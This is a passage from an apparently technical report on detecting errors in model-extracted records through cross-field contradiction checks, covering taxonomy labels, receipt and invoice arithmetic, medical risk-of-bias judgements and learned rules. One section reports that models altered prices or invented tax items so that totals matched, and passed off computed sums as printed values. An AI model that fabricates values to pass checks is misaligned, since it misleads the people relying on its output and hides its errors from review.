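Despite its name, this measure needs labels, and it doesn't distinguish contradictions from errors that are consistent across levels. For example, classifying an oak as a rose at every level scores 0, even though the answers agree with each other. Species accuracy helps separate the two. A species determines every level above it, so if the species is right and a higher level is wrong, the answers contradict the taxonomy. Subtracting HCA from species accuracy therefore gives a minimum rate of contradiction, and dividing that difference by $1-\text{HCA}$ gives a minimum flag recall.

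| Model and images | Species right | Every level right | Contradictory, at least | Flag recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plants | 63.0% | 35.5% | 27.4% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, plants | 55.0% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, plants | 42.6% | 19.2% | 23.4% | 29% |
| BioCLIP 2, plants | 95.3% | 37.9% | 57.4% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, birds | 87.3% | 82.0% | 5.3% | 29% |

BioCLIP 2 is specialized for organisms, and the others are general-purpose. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may give fewer contradictory answers. Unlike a model filling in an ordinary record, a model in this test answers each level without access to its other answers.

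The smaller open models produce contradictions partly because they haven't learned the taxonomy. When Tan and colleagues replaced the plant photographs with the species' names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right only 64.2% of the time. GPT-4o's figure was 96.7%, so its contradictions on photographs must have another cause.

Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the species correctly, it also got all the higher levels right for 43.6% of plants, 47.6% of animals and 66.2% of birds. In the remaining cases the error was in a higher level, although higher levels are usually easier to identify. A reviewer who always trusted the easier field would have replaced a correct species with a wrong one.

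They also trained a version of the model to list the whole path before answering, using only plants. It learned to begin every list with the plant kingdom, and its HCA on animals fell from 19.9% to 4.3%. It still chose the right species for 38.5% of the animals, so at least 34% of its animal records contradicted the taxonomy. A rule check would have revealed this fault without labels.

The final method first predicts the species and then uses that prediction to answer the other questions. On plants, it raised HCA to 63.0% and species accuracy to 74.4%. If the predicted species is wrong, though, the later answers may also be wrong in a way that is consistent with it.

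A developer who has the taxonomy can use a program to look up the higher levels from the species instead of relying on the model for them. This would raise the share of fully correct paths on plants from 37.9% to 95.3% for BioCLIP 2, and from 35.5% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. But as with forced invoice totals, the looked-up levels will match the species even when it is wrong, so the developer should still compare them with the model's own answers.

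## Experiments on records extracted from documents

Receipts and invoices suit contradiction checks better than photographs do, because they usually show the same charges several times, as items, a subtotal, tax and a total. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) tested arithmetic rules on receipts in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, and published enough figures to calculate the precision and recall of the rules' flags. On the easier of two collections, the rules caught a little under half of the wrong records.

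### The schema and the three filters

The schema has 53 fields on three levels: the whole receipt, its line items, and the parts of a line item. Nearly all the fields are amounts, rates or quantities. Equations connect fields within and across levels. For example, the receipt's taxable amount must equal the sum of the items' net amounts.

The model works from the receipt's text, which comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image into text. Models that accept images also get the picture. The output then goes through three filters in order:

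- **Syntax:** the output parses as JSON and fits the schema.
- **Verbatim:** every extracted value appears in the OCR text exactly as the model wrote it.
- **Arithmetic:** the values satisfy every equation that the program can evaluate.

Only the arithmetic filter uses cross-field rules. The verbatim filter compares the record with the document, so it catches an invented number but not a real number in the wrong field. It also rejects a value that the model read correctly from the image if the OCR software misread it.

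The two sides of an equation may differ by up to 0.5%, to allow for rounding. On the furniture invoice, that is 1.10 on a total of 220.00, so a total misread as 221.00 would pass.

### Missing amounts

Few receipts show all 53 fields, so before checking the rules, the program calculates whatever missing values it can. For instance, if the model extracted a net total and a tax rate, the program calculates the tax. It keeps filling in values this way until it can calculate nothing more. Some fields also have default values, such as zero for a prior balance. If an equation still lacks a value, the program skips it, and the record passes if it satisfies the rest.

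Both steps make it easier for an incomplete record to pass. Suppose a model reads the desk lamp's price as 80 instead of 60, extracts the chair and the 10% tax rate correctly, and leaves out the other amounts. The program calculates a subtotal of 220, a tax of 22 and a total of 242. Every equation holds because the program used the equations to calculate these numbers. If the model had also extracted the printed total of 220, the record would have contradicted itself, since the subtotal and tax add up to 242.

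A developer should store calculated values separately from extracted ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly recommends reporting arithmetic checks as separate results, so that a value with no support in the document isn't missed just because the numbers add up.

### How many wrong receipts the filters catch

Hemmer and colleagues relabeled two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE, to fit their schema. They trained Ministral 8B, a small language model from October 2024, on the human labels and tested it on other receipts. The paper doesn't state the size of the test sets, but its percentages fit 100 receipts for CORD and 332 for SROIE, and the counts below assume those sizes.

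| | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts tested | 100 | 332 |
| Records entirely right | 74 | 56 |
| Records that pass all filters | 85 | 154 |
| Pass and entirely right | 71 | 39 |
| Pass but wrong | 14 | 115 |
| Flagged and wrong | 12 | 161 |
| Flagged but right | 3 | 17 |
| Flag precision | 80% | 90% |
| Flag recall | 46% | 58% |

On CORD, every record passed the syntax and verbatim filters, so all 15 flags came from the arithmetic check. By the Bayes formula given earlier, passing the checks lowered the chance that a record was wrong from 26% to 16%. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 29% to 65% for recall and about 55% to 93% for precision.

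The higher precision on SROIE is less impressive than it looks because the model got 83% of those records wrong. Flagging receipts at random would have given a precision of 83%, compared with 26% on CORD.

The two filters that removed SROIE records also performed very differently. The verbatim filter flagged 129 records, of which 113 (88%) were wrong, barely better than the 83% expected from flagging records at random. The arithmetic filter then flagged 49 of the remaining 203 records, and 48 of those were wrong, but it missed another 115 wrong records.

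Without the verbatim filter, the arithmetic rules would have flagged 84 of the 332 SROIE records. Between 67 and 83 of those were wrong, so the arithmetic rules alone have a recall of 24% to 30%, well below the 46% on CORD. The range is narrow because only 16 of the records the verbatim filter removed were right.

Part of the low recall comes from the strict scoring, which counts a record as wrong even if the only mistake is in an item's name. The F1 score, which falls for both wrong and missed values, was 80.6 out of 100 on SROIE, although only 17% of the records were entirely right. Among the records that passed all the filters, it was 90.6.

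### Correct labels that break the rules

The arithmetic filter flagged three CORD records that were entirely right. "Right" here means that the record matches the human label, so those three labels must break the rules too. Across the whole collections, 3.5% of the CORD labels and 4.5% of the SROIE labels still broke a rule after an annotator had corrected them. Hemmer and colleagues list the causes from most to least common:

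- The program misinterpreted a period or comma in a number.
- The schema didn't cover the receipt's arithmetic, for instance when a discount appeared only as a percentage.
- Part of the receipt was cut off or unreadable.
- The receipt itself was added up wrongly or rounded too much.

These equations are therefore soft rules in practice. On CORD they gave a false alarm for 3 of the 74 correct records, or 4%.

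The annotator used rule violations to find mistakes in the older labels, so label mistakes that violated no rule were more likely to remain. If the model reads one of these mislabeled fields correctly, the record is scored as wrong. Because its numbers are consistent, the record then looks like an error that the rules missed. True recall may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

### Models without training on receipts

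Hemmer and colleagues also tested two models from 2024, Ministral 8B and Pixtral 12B (which accepts images), without training them on receipts. Hardly any of the records these models extracted were entirely correct.

| Model and collection | Pass all filters | Entirely right among those | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, CORD | 44 of 100 | 2 | 57% |
| Ministral, CORD | 25 of 100 | 0 | 75% |
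| Pixtral, SROIE | 66 of 332 | 0 | 80% |
| Ministral, SROIE | 39 of 332 | 0 | 88% |

Recall was higher here than for the trained model on both collections, but even in the best case, only 4.5% of the records that passed were entirely correct. The filters did select better records, since Pixtral's F1 score on CORD was 69.0 for all records and 74.0 for those that passed.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute this to the missing fields. When a model extracts only a few values, the program calculates most of the record, and the more fields a model tries to extract, the more likely it is to break a rule. The image classifiers that predicted "no" for most attributes benefited in the same way. A team that compares models by the share of records that pass could choose the one that leaves the most fields blank. The team could detect this by recording how many rules the program could evaluate for each record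 using only extracted values.

### Keeping an output that passes

A developer could also run the model several times on each receipt and keep an output that passes. Hemmer and colleagues tried this with Pixtral. When several outputs passed, they kept the one with the highest average probability per token.

| Outputs per receipt | CORD: pass | CORD: entirely right | SROIE: pass | SROIE: entirely right |
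|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 2 | 66 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 3 | 91 | 0 |
| 8 | 76 | 3 | 142 | 0 |
| 16 | 83 | 3 | 170 | 0 |

With 16 outputs instead of one, nearly twice as many CORD receipts had a record that passed, but only one more passing record was entirely right. The number of wrong records that passed rose from 42 to 80. The F1 score of the passing records fell from 74.0 to 71.5 on CORD and from 45.4 to 41.9 on SROIE.

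Each extra output is another chance to make an error without contradictions between fields, and this method keeps such outputs. Unlike repeated-sampling consistency, it doesn't check whether the outputs agree with each other. The kept records also don't show how many outputs passed, although a receipt for which only one output in 16 passes deserves more suspicion than one for which all 16 pass.

The researchers wanted more passing records to train other models. They trained each of three models twice on Pixtral's CORD records, once on all of them and once on only those that passed. Training on only the passing records raised the F1 score by 2 to 8 points. The share of new records that satisfied the arithmetic rules rose by 15 to 19 points, but the number entirely right hardly changed (from 5 to 6, 9 to 7, and 6 to 8 out of 100). For Ministral, the number of records that were consistent but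 wrong rose from at most 62 to at least 75. Training on passing records therefore reduced contradictions more than errors, so a contradiction check would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

### Newer models

Ministral and Pixtral are small and about two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a mix of 900 real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Between 52% and 64% of the extracted values matched the answer key, depending on the model and document collection.

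They then used 34 measurements to train a separate program to predict whether each value was right. These covered how legible the value was, where it was on the page, whether it satisfied format and arithmetic rules, and whether the other model gave the same value. A standard method of dividing credit among the measurements attributed only about 12% of the program's predictions to the rules and the other model's agreement combined, with agreement contributing more. The researchers conclude that the rules "add little marginal signal" because the errors were well-formed.

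One model confused an invoice's sender with its recipient, and in another case it gave the time of printing as the date of issue. No equation includes those fields. On the real invoices, only five of the 19 fields are amounts that an equation could connect. The order forms have only one amount, so it can't be checked against a sum. The prompt also told the models that the gross total equals net plus tax, which may have encouraged consistent answers.

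This doesn't measure flag recall, because if a misread total is also blurry, the program may rely on the blur. The arithmetic then gets little credit, even though it could have caught the error alone.

Newer models can also make the numbers add up by changing them. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, collected 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills and examined the errors of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller model they had trained. The models, especially Gemini, sometimes altered an item's price or invented a tax item so that the items matched the total. When the total wasn't visible, they sometimes added up the items and reported the sum as if it were printed. This has the same effect as the calculation step used by Hemmer and colleagues, except that nobody can tell afterwards which numbers came from the page. Wang and colleagues don't count how often this happened,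 so its effect on recall is unknown.

### Pass rates next to accuracy

Some studies report accuracy and the pass rate of consistency checks separately. In *Invoice Information Extraction*, Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025) ran two systems on 102 invoices. LlamaExtractor, which uses a language model to fill in a schema, got 94% of the fields right, and its output passed 93% of the consistency checks. Docling, which analyzes the page layout, got 63% of the fields right, and its output passed 80% of the checks.

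The more accurate system passed more checks, which is what one would hope. But 94% and 93% don't show whether the failed checks were on the invoices with errors. Suppose there are 100 invoices with 20 fields each and one check per invoice. Then 120 fields are wrong and seven invoices fail. Very different situations fit these numbers:

| Where the 120 wrong fields are | Flag precision | Flag recall |
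|---|---|---|
| All in the seven invoices that fail | 100% | 100% |
| Spread over all 100 invoices | 100% | 7% |
| All in the 93 that pass; the seven are faithful copies of invoices with wrong sums | 0% | 0% |

A study can tell these apart only if it reports how many invoices were right and how many were wrong, both among those that failed the check and among those that passed. Two systems can also differ in which fields they get wrong. Docling had about six times as many wrong fields as LlamaExtractor (37% against 6%) but only about three times as many failed checks, so comparing failure rates doesn't reliably show how much error rates differ.

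Without an answer key, the only measure available is the share of consistency checks that the output passes. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 1,054 pages of tables from the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka. The budget has totals at every level of its hierarchy, which the researchers used to run 2,311 checks. The output passed 84% of them.

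That average combines two checks. One compares the sum of the individual spending items with the total above them, and it passed 80% of the time. The other compares a total that appears in two different tables, and it passed 96% of the time. The sum check has more ways to fail, because any wrong or missing item can break it. The comparison between tables is also closer to a second reading of the same figure, because the model extracts the two totals from different pages.

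For each failure, the software reports the page, row and column, so a person has only a few numbers to compare with the page. In one example on page 3, the sums matched for the actual spending of 2018–19 and the budget for 2020–21 but not for the two sets of 2019–20 figures. The pass rates are better understood as a guide to where errors are than as accuracy metrics, which is how Aggarwal and colleagues describe them.

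### Medical judgements that follow from sub-answers

Researchers use a questionnaire from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns the questionnaire's second version, RoB 2.0, into a test of consistency.

A complete assessment has 28 fields. There are 22 questions about details such as whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting. The answers determine a label of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five areas, and those five labels determine an overall judgement. This gives three sets of rules:

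- Ten of the questions apply only after certain earlier answers. Otherwise the answer must be "not applicable".
- A decision chart gives the correct label for each combination of answers in an area.
- The overall judgement is the worst of the five labels.

Ten models assessed 626 results from 201 trials, once each. In a typical record, the model answered the questions for an area and then chose the label itself, without a program applying the chart.

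The models followed the rule about inapplicable questions in 68% to 99% of cases, and their labels agreed with their own answers in 51% to 88%. The overall judgement agreed with the labels in 94% to 100% of cases, but this step was the easiest because a separate prompt listed the five labels and the model only had to pick the worst.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but only 45% of its assessments were consistent throughout. Huang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" compounding of errors, though much of the drop would occur even if the errors were independent. If each of the five labels independently had an 87.6% chance of fitting the answers, all five would fit 52% of the time, compared with the observed 47%.

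These models contradicted themselves far more often than those in Amit Verma's study, which had easier rules. Here the models had to follow a decision chart with several steps. They did worst on departures from the planned treatment, where agreement between their labels and answers ranged from 23% to 72%.

Huang and colleagues also compared the labels from eight of the models with those of human experts. The last column below shows the highest possible flag recall, calculated as if every contradiction involved a wrong label.

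| Model | Label fits own answers | Label matches experts | Label calculated from answers matches experts | Flag recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 54% |
| GPT 5.1 | 78.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5% | 46.4% | 66.6% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.1% | 36.8% | 57.7% | 63% |
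| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 75% |

The eighth model, DeepSeek V3.2, had labels that fit its answers 80% of the time and matched the experts 51% of the time. The confidence intervals suggest that its accuracy was calculated from only about half of the assessments, so the two figures can't give a reliable limit on recall.

More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.94 between the two rates across the eight models. In the road-scene study, by contrast, more accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules. Within one model, however, consistency is weak evidence that a label is correct. At least 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels fit its answers but differed from the experts' labels. The most accurate model also has the lowest upper limit on recall, because its output contained the fewest contradictions.

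Huang and colleagues also count the cases in which exactly one of the two labels, the model's own or the calculated one, matched the experts'. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these cases make up 29% of the labels. That is impossible if the two labels differ in only 12% of cases, because exactly one can match only when they differ. The rates in the table don't conflict in this way.

The benchmark also treats a rule with exceptions as absolute. In one example, it counts a contradiction because Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four areas "some concerns" but the trial high risk overall. As Huang and colleagues mention, though, RoB 2.0 allows a higher overall rating when several areas raise concerns. The experts rated this trial "some concerns", so the model disagreed with them, but its fields didn't necessarily contradict each other.

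Calculating the label from the answers raised Qwen3's accuracy, as judged against experts, by 23.5 points. The whole gain came from the 48.6% of cases where its label and answers disagreed, so in those cases the calculated label was right at least 48% of the time and the model's own label at most 26%. For GPT 5.1, the two labels were almost equally accurate overall, but in the area about departures from the planned treatment, the model's own labels were right 65% of the time and the calculated ones 46%. A team therefore needs a labeled sample of its own model's output before deciding which side of a contradiction to trust.

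## How the rules are written or learned

A contradiction check depends on the quality of its rules, which can come from domain experts, from a program that searches data for patterns, or from a language model. The evidence for these sources is uneven. The main study of expert rules measured the precision of the flags but not recall, and most tests of model-written rules use errors that the researchers planted.

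### Rules written by experts

People who work with a model often know its typical mistakes. Engineers at a self-driving car company had noticed that their camera model and their LIDAR model (LIDAR measures distance with lasers) sometimes disagreed about where vehicles were. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such observations into model assertions. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means that it found no problem. For the two sensors, it works like this:

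```
unmatched = 0
for each vehicle the LIDAR model found:
    if no vehicle from the camera model overlaps it:
        unmatched = unmatched + 1
severity = unmatched
```

If the severity is above zero, at least one of the two models is wrong. The loop goes through only the vehicles that the LIDAR model found, so it misses any vehicle that only the camera model found or that neither model found.

Kang and colleagues also built a simpler interface for a common kind of assertion, in which outputs that share an identifier must share certain attributes. In television news, the identifier can be a person's name and the attributes their gender and hair color. The developer supplies one function that returns the identifier and another that returns the attributes. The software then generates the checks and proposes corrections, using the most common value by default. For invoices, the identifier could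 be the supplier's name and the attribute its tax number. Because the check compares invoices with each other, it can catch a misread tax number that no rule within a single invoice covers.

To measure precision, the researchers checked 50 flagged samples by hand for each of six assertions. The model was wrong in all 50 samples for three assertions, and in 98%, 96% and 88% of them for the other three. For the two assertions that tracked vehicles from frame to frame, every false flag came from a tracking mistake. Even where all 50 flags were correct, the true precision could still be about 93%. The news footage also came from broadcasts already known to have problems. Some of the flagged errors in traffic video were among the model's most confident 6% of detections, so a check based on low confidence would have missed them.

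Retraining on flagged data also improved the models. A vehicle detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 after training on 1,000 video frames, 750 of them flagged, with the software's corrections in place of human labels. Part of that gain may come from training on footage from the right camera, because the detector had previously seen only still images. On heart recordings, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%. When people labeled the frames instead, using the assertions to help choose frames reached the target score with 40% fewer labels than choosing at random.

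The models in that study are long out of date, but later work applied the idea to language models. Developers who notice a recurring error usually add an instruction to the prompt, but the model may still fail to follow it. *SPADE* (2024) therefore derives assertions from the history of changes to a prompt. It analyzes 19 sets of prompt versions and treats each added instruction as a sign of what the developer wanted to check.

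### Rules learned from a model's mistakes

A program can also learn rules from examples of a model's errors. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels a car's make and country:

$$\text{error}_{\text{Toyota}}(x) \leftarrow \text{predicts}_{\text{Toyota}}(x) \wedge \text{predicts}_{\text{US}}(x)$$

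If the model predicts Toyota and the origin is the US, the rule flags "Toyota" as the suspected error. An ordinary cross-field rule would detect only that the two labels conflict, not which one to suspect. Toyota builds cars in the United States, so the rule holds without exception only if "origin" means the company's home country.

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, learned such rules for images with a broad label and a specific one, such as "tank" and "T-14". For each label, the program starts with a list of possible warning signs. These include the model's own label at the other level, the labels from a second model, and the answers of small classifiers that each recognize one class. The program then looks for the set of warning signs with the highest F1 score for detecting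 errors:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{errors flagged}}{\text{all flags} + \text{all errors}}$$

The method adds one sign at a time, choosing the one that adds the fewest flags per additional error caught. When no remaining sign catches more errors, it returns to the best set it found.

This process can recover the hierarchy without being given it. If "tank" is usually wrong when the specific label is a rocket launcher, the program learns that the two labels don't go together. Kricheli and colleagues report recovering most of the true constraints. The process can't recover a constraint that the model never broke on the training images, because a rule for it would catch no errors. It can also treat a possible pair of labels as a contradiction if the model is usually wrong when it predicts that pair.

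The next table compares the learned rules with a neural network trained to predict errors. The last column shows the highest flag recall possible from contradictions between the two labels alone. This is the share of contradictory records divided by the share of records with a wrong specific label.

| Images | F1, learned rules | F1, neural network | Contradictory | Specific label wrong | Recall of contradictions, at most |
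|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 83.2% | 80.2% | 7.8% | 45.7% | 17% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 77.8% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 8% |
| Open Images, 36 classes | 65.8% | 63.7% | 3.0% | 42.3% | 7% |

Checking for contradictions alone could not have achieved an F1 score above 29% on any of these collections, even with perfect precision. Most of the detection must have come from the other warning signs, mainly disagreement with other models.

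Kricheli and colleagues then retrained the classifiers to respect the recovered constraints. On Open Images, the share of contradictory records fell by 43%, but the share with a wrong specific label fell by only 6%. Training the bird classifier for consistency also reduced contradictions more than errors.

Learning these rules requires labeled images to identify which predictions were wrong, but the method needs no labels once the rules are in use.

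### When a learned rule improves precision

Suppose software discards a "Toyota" label whenever the rule flags it. Let $P$ be the share of Toyota labels that are right, $q$ the share that the rule flags, and $f$ the rule's flag precision. Shakarian and colleagues prove, without assuming independent errors, that discarding the flagged labels changes $P$ by

$$\Delta P = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\bigl(f - (1-P)\bigr)$$

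The rule raises precision exactly when $f$ is greater than $1-P$, meaning that flagged Toyota labels are wrong more often than Toyota labels in general. Suppose 800 of 1,000 Toyota labels are right, and the rule flags 100 labels, of which 70 are wrong. Discarding those 100 leaves 770 right labels out of 900, so precision rises from 80% to 85.6%. The other 30 flagged cars were Toyotas, and the classifier now misses them. Discarding labels can never raise the share of Toyotas that the classifier finds.

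This requirement is easy for a rule to meet. If 99% of the Toyota labels are right, a rule with a flag precision of 5% discards 19 right labels for every wrong one but still raises the precision of the labels that remain.

Replacing a flagged label is harder than discarding it. Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged cars are Dodges, and no other make is more common among the wrong labels. If the classifier's Dodge labels are right 80% of the time, relabeling all 100 cars as Dodges would lower the precision of "Dodge", because only 40% of the new labels would be right. Shakarian and colleagues use this to explain why finding errors seemed easier than correcting them in earlier experiments.

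They also point out that logical contradictions remain evidence of error when the data change, because the contradictory combinations are impossible in any dataset. A rule based on patterns in one model's outputs may stop working when the images or the model change.

### Rules that merely fit the sample

Database researchers have programs that can search a table for rules without needing labeled errors. The rules are denial constraints, which forbid a combination of conditions, much like Fellegi and Holt's rules. One might forbid any order whose delivery date is earlier than its dispatch date. A denial constraint can also compare two rows, for instance to forbid two customers from having the same account number. *EviDC* (2026) addresses how to update these constraints when the table changes.

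A combination of attributes can be missing from a table by chance and be mistaken for one that a rule excludes. If two unrelated attributes each occur in 2% of records, they occur together in 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A table of 500 records then has an 82% chance of containing no record with both, which would make them look mutually exclusive. Among 20 unrelated attributes this rare, there are 190 pairs, and about 156 of them would look mutually exclusive. A table needs about 7,500 records to have a 95% chance of containing a given pair at least once.

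Real tables also contain errors, so some programs accept a rule even if a few records break it. These programs would keep a true rule like the one dropped from the road-scene study, but they also accept soft rules, which correct records can break.

### Rules drafted by language models

A language model can use the meaning of the columns to propose rules that make sense as well as fit the table. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was given descriptions of the columns and 100 sample rows, then wrote rules as code. A program tested every rule on all the rows available for rule-writing and returned up to 20 counterexamples for each rule that failed. The model could revise each rule up to three times.

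The researchers had a list of known rules for three tables. They tested the models' rules on held-out rows, half valid and half altered to break a known rule. The results table gives the share of altered rows that the models' rules caught.

| Kind of rule | Model | One prompt | With testing and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 100% |
| Equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 99.6% |
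| Inequalities | GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 83.3% |
| Inequalities | Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 91.9% |
| Allowed combinations of categories | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.2% | 97.4% |
| Allowed combinations of categories | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.2% | 96.3% |

With one prompt, the main problem for categories seems to have been missing rules rather than false ones. Both models were 72.1% accurate. This is exactly the accuracy expected if the rules worked perfectly on 44.2% of the tests and didn't exist for the rest, where accepting every row is right half the time (0.442 + 0.558 ÷ 2 = 0.721).

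The testing step accepts any rule that at most 0.5% of the relevant rows break, so an accepted rule may still be false. Zhao and colleagues write that the step establishes "empirical consistency, not semantic correctness". The results also depend on the sample. When the researchers repeated the process on three random samples, each containing 70% of a table about news articles, the number of accepted inequalities ranged from 0 to 17.

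In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models one faulty record at a time and asked for rules that would catch its error. The average F1 score across nine kinds of error was 0.66, and contradictions between fields scored lowest, at 0.40. Rules that caught the contradiction they were written from also caught 67% of similar contradictions on average, compared with 88% for all kinds of error.

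Austrian addresses show why these rules are hard to write. The postal code 4232 covers nine municipalities, so a rule that accepts only one of them would flag correct addresses in the other eight. To avoid this, the rule needs a full list of the permitted pairs of postal code and municipality.

Glock and colleagues used labeled data to filter the rules. The rules that raised no false alarms together caught at least half of the faulty records on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a table of tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. The researchers appear to have scored the final rules on the same data they used to select them, so the lack of false alarms is partly a result of the selection.

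Models can also extract rules from written guidelines. In *GUIDE* (2026), they produced 3,896 rules from 115 company documents. The evaluation classed 3.2% of the rules as hallucinated and sent 28.6% to a person, mostly because those rules covered the main case but missed edge conditions. Missing an edge condition can turn a hard rule into a soft one. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, models that wrote decision rules for doctors also left out some of the clinicians' own rules.

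### Letting the model read and the program check

A language model can also help apply rules people have written. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents PROVE, a system for checking the tables in clinical trial reports. One check recalculates each percentage from its count and denominator. Another tests whether the patients with a specific side effect outnumber those with any side effect, which would be a contradiction.

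These checks fail if the program doesn't recognize a row. A row labeled "patients with any side effect" in one table may be labeled "subjects with at least one adverse event" in another. In PROVE, a language model (GPT-5.2 in the test) matches each label to a standard concept, and ordinary code does all the arithmetic and determines whether a rule is broken.

The researchers generated ten artificial trial reports and planted 15 errors in each. When the labels matched its vocabulary, the program found every error without a language model and raised no false alarms. The researchers then reworded some labels.

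| How labels were matched | Precision | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 98.6% | 52.7% |
| Similar spelling | 98.8% | 58.8% |
| Similar meaning, by a small embedding model | 98.6% | 52.7% |
| Language model | 100% | 99.3% |
| Manual review by statisticians | 52.6% | 46.7% |

The language model barely changed precision but nearly doubled the share of errors found, because it let the existing rules run on more rows. The comparison with people is less informative, since seven statisticians each spent only 15 minutes to an hour reviewing one report without AI, far less time than a full quality check takes.

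The 99.3% also isn't an estimate of how many real errors PROVE would find, because Lu and colleagues planted only errors of kinds that its rules cover. Their test therefore couldn't include a coherent error or an error for which nobody had written a rule.

### The cost of a soft rule

False alarms take up reviewers' time. In financial auditing, *LAVA* (2026) lists costly investigations, delays and loss of trust among their effects. When the exceptions to a rule are people, false alarms affect some people more than others.

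The rule that a pregnant patient's recorded sex is female has exceptions, because some transgender men become pregnant and their records may say "male". Suppose a hospital uses a model to extract both fields from 10,000 letters about pregnant patients. Twenty letters are about transgender men recorded as male, and the model extracts both fields correctly. For ten of the other letters, it writes "male" by mistake. The rule flags 30 records, of which only ten are wrong.

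The false-alarm rate is 0.2% among all correct records (20 of 9,990) but 100% among those for the transgender men. Each new letter about them raises the same flag and waits for a reviewer. If software repairs the record automatically, it replaces a correct value with a false one, either in the patient's sex or in the pregnancy field. Retraining the model on those repairs would teach it to make the same mistake.

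Testing the rule on data would not remove it, because only 0.2% of the records in a table with no errors would break it, and Zhao and colleagues allow 0.5%. They warn that discovered rules may encode historical biases and need review by someone who knows the domain.

Some methods make such exceptions even harder to see. Akella, Narayanam and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation*, remove statistically unusual rows before a language model writes any rules. This improved error detection on most of their tables, where the unusual rows often contained planted errors. But a statistical filter can't reliably distinguish a corrupted row from a rare and correct one. Their system also wrote two conflicting rules about gender, one allowing only "Male" and "Female" and the other also allowing "Other", because the model was given different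 samples. These are schema rules, but sampling can affect cross-field rules in the same way.

If the hospital dropped the rule, it would miss the ten misread letters. It could instead have someone reread each flagged letter and store each confirmed exception, so that the patient's next letter passes. To check other rules for the same problem, it would need to measure false alarms separately for different groups of patients. That requires labeled records, and a random sample of 500 letters would include, on average, only one about a transgender man.

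## Comparing repeated outputs for the same input

Comparing several outputs for the same document can reveal errors in fields that no rule covers, such as the item descriptions on an invoice. The outputs can differ because a language model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

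The idea began as a way to improve answers rather than check them. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had models solve each reasoning problem several times and kept the most common final answer, which they called self-consistency. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, compares a model's text with other samples to find statements that the model may have made up. Semantic entropy, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, first groups the samples by meaning, so that "desk lamp" and "lamp for a desk" count as the same answer. If a share $p_m$ of the samples falls into group $m$, the entropy is

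$$H=-\sum_m p_m\log_2 p_m$$

The entropy is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing, and 0.97 if three of five are "desk lamp" and two are "desk clamp". The method treats high entropy as a sign of error.

### Agreement field by field

The simplest score for a field is the share of outputs that give the same value as the original output. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) compares an answer with $K$ further samples. If $a$ of them match it, the score is

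$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1+a}{1+K}$$

The original counts as agreeing with itself, so with four extra runs the lowest possible score is 20%.

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) uses agreement between runs to label confidence in numbers extracted from medical studies. A number gets "high" confidence only if every run returns it and the model didn't have to calculate or infer anything. It gets "medium" if at least half of the runs match, but not all.

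When a field has only one true value, disagreement between runs proves that at least one run produced a wrong value, but the record the company keeps may still have the right one. A record that breaks a hard rule must itself contain an error.

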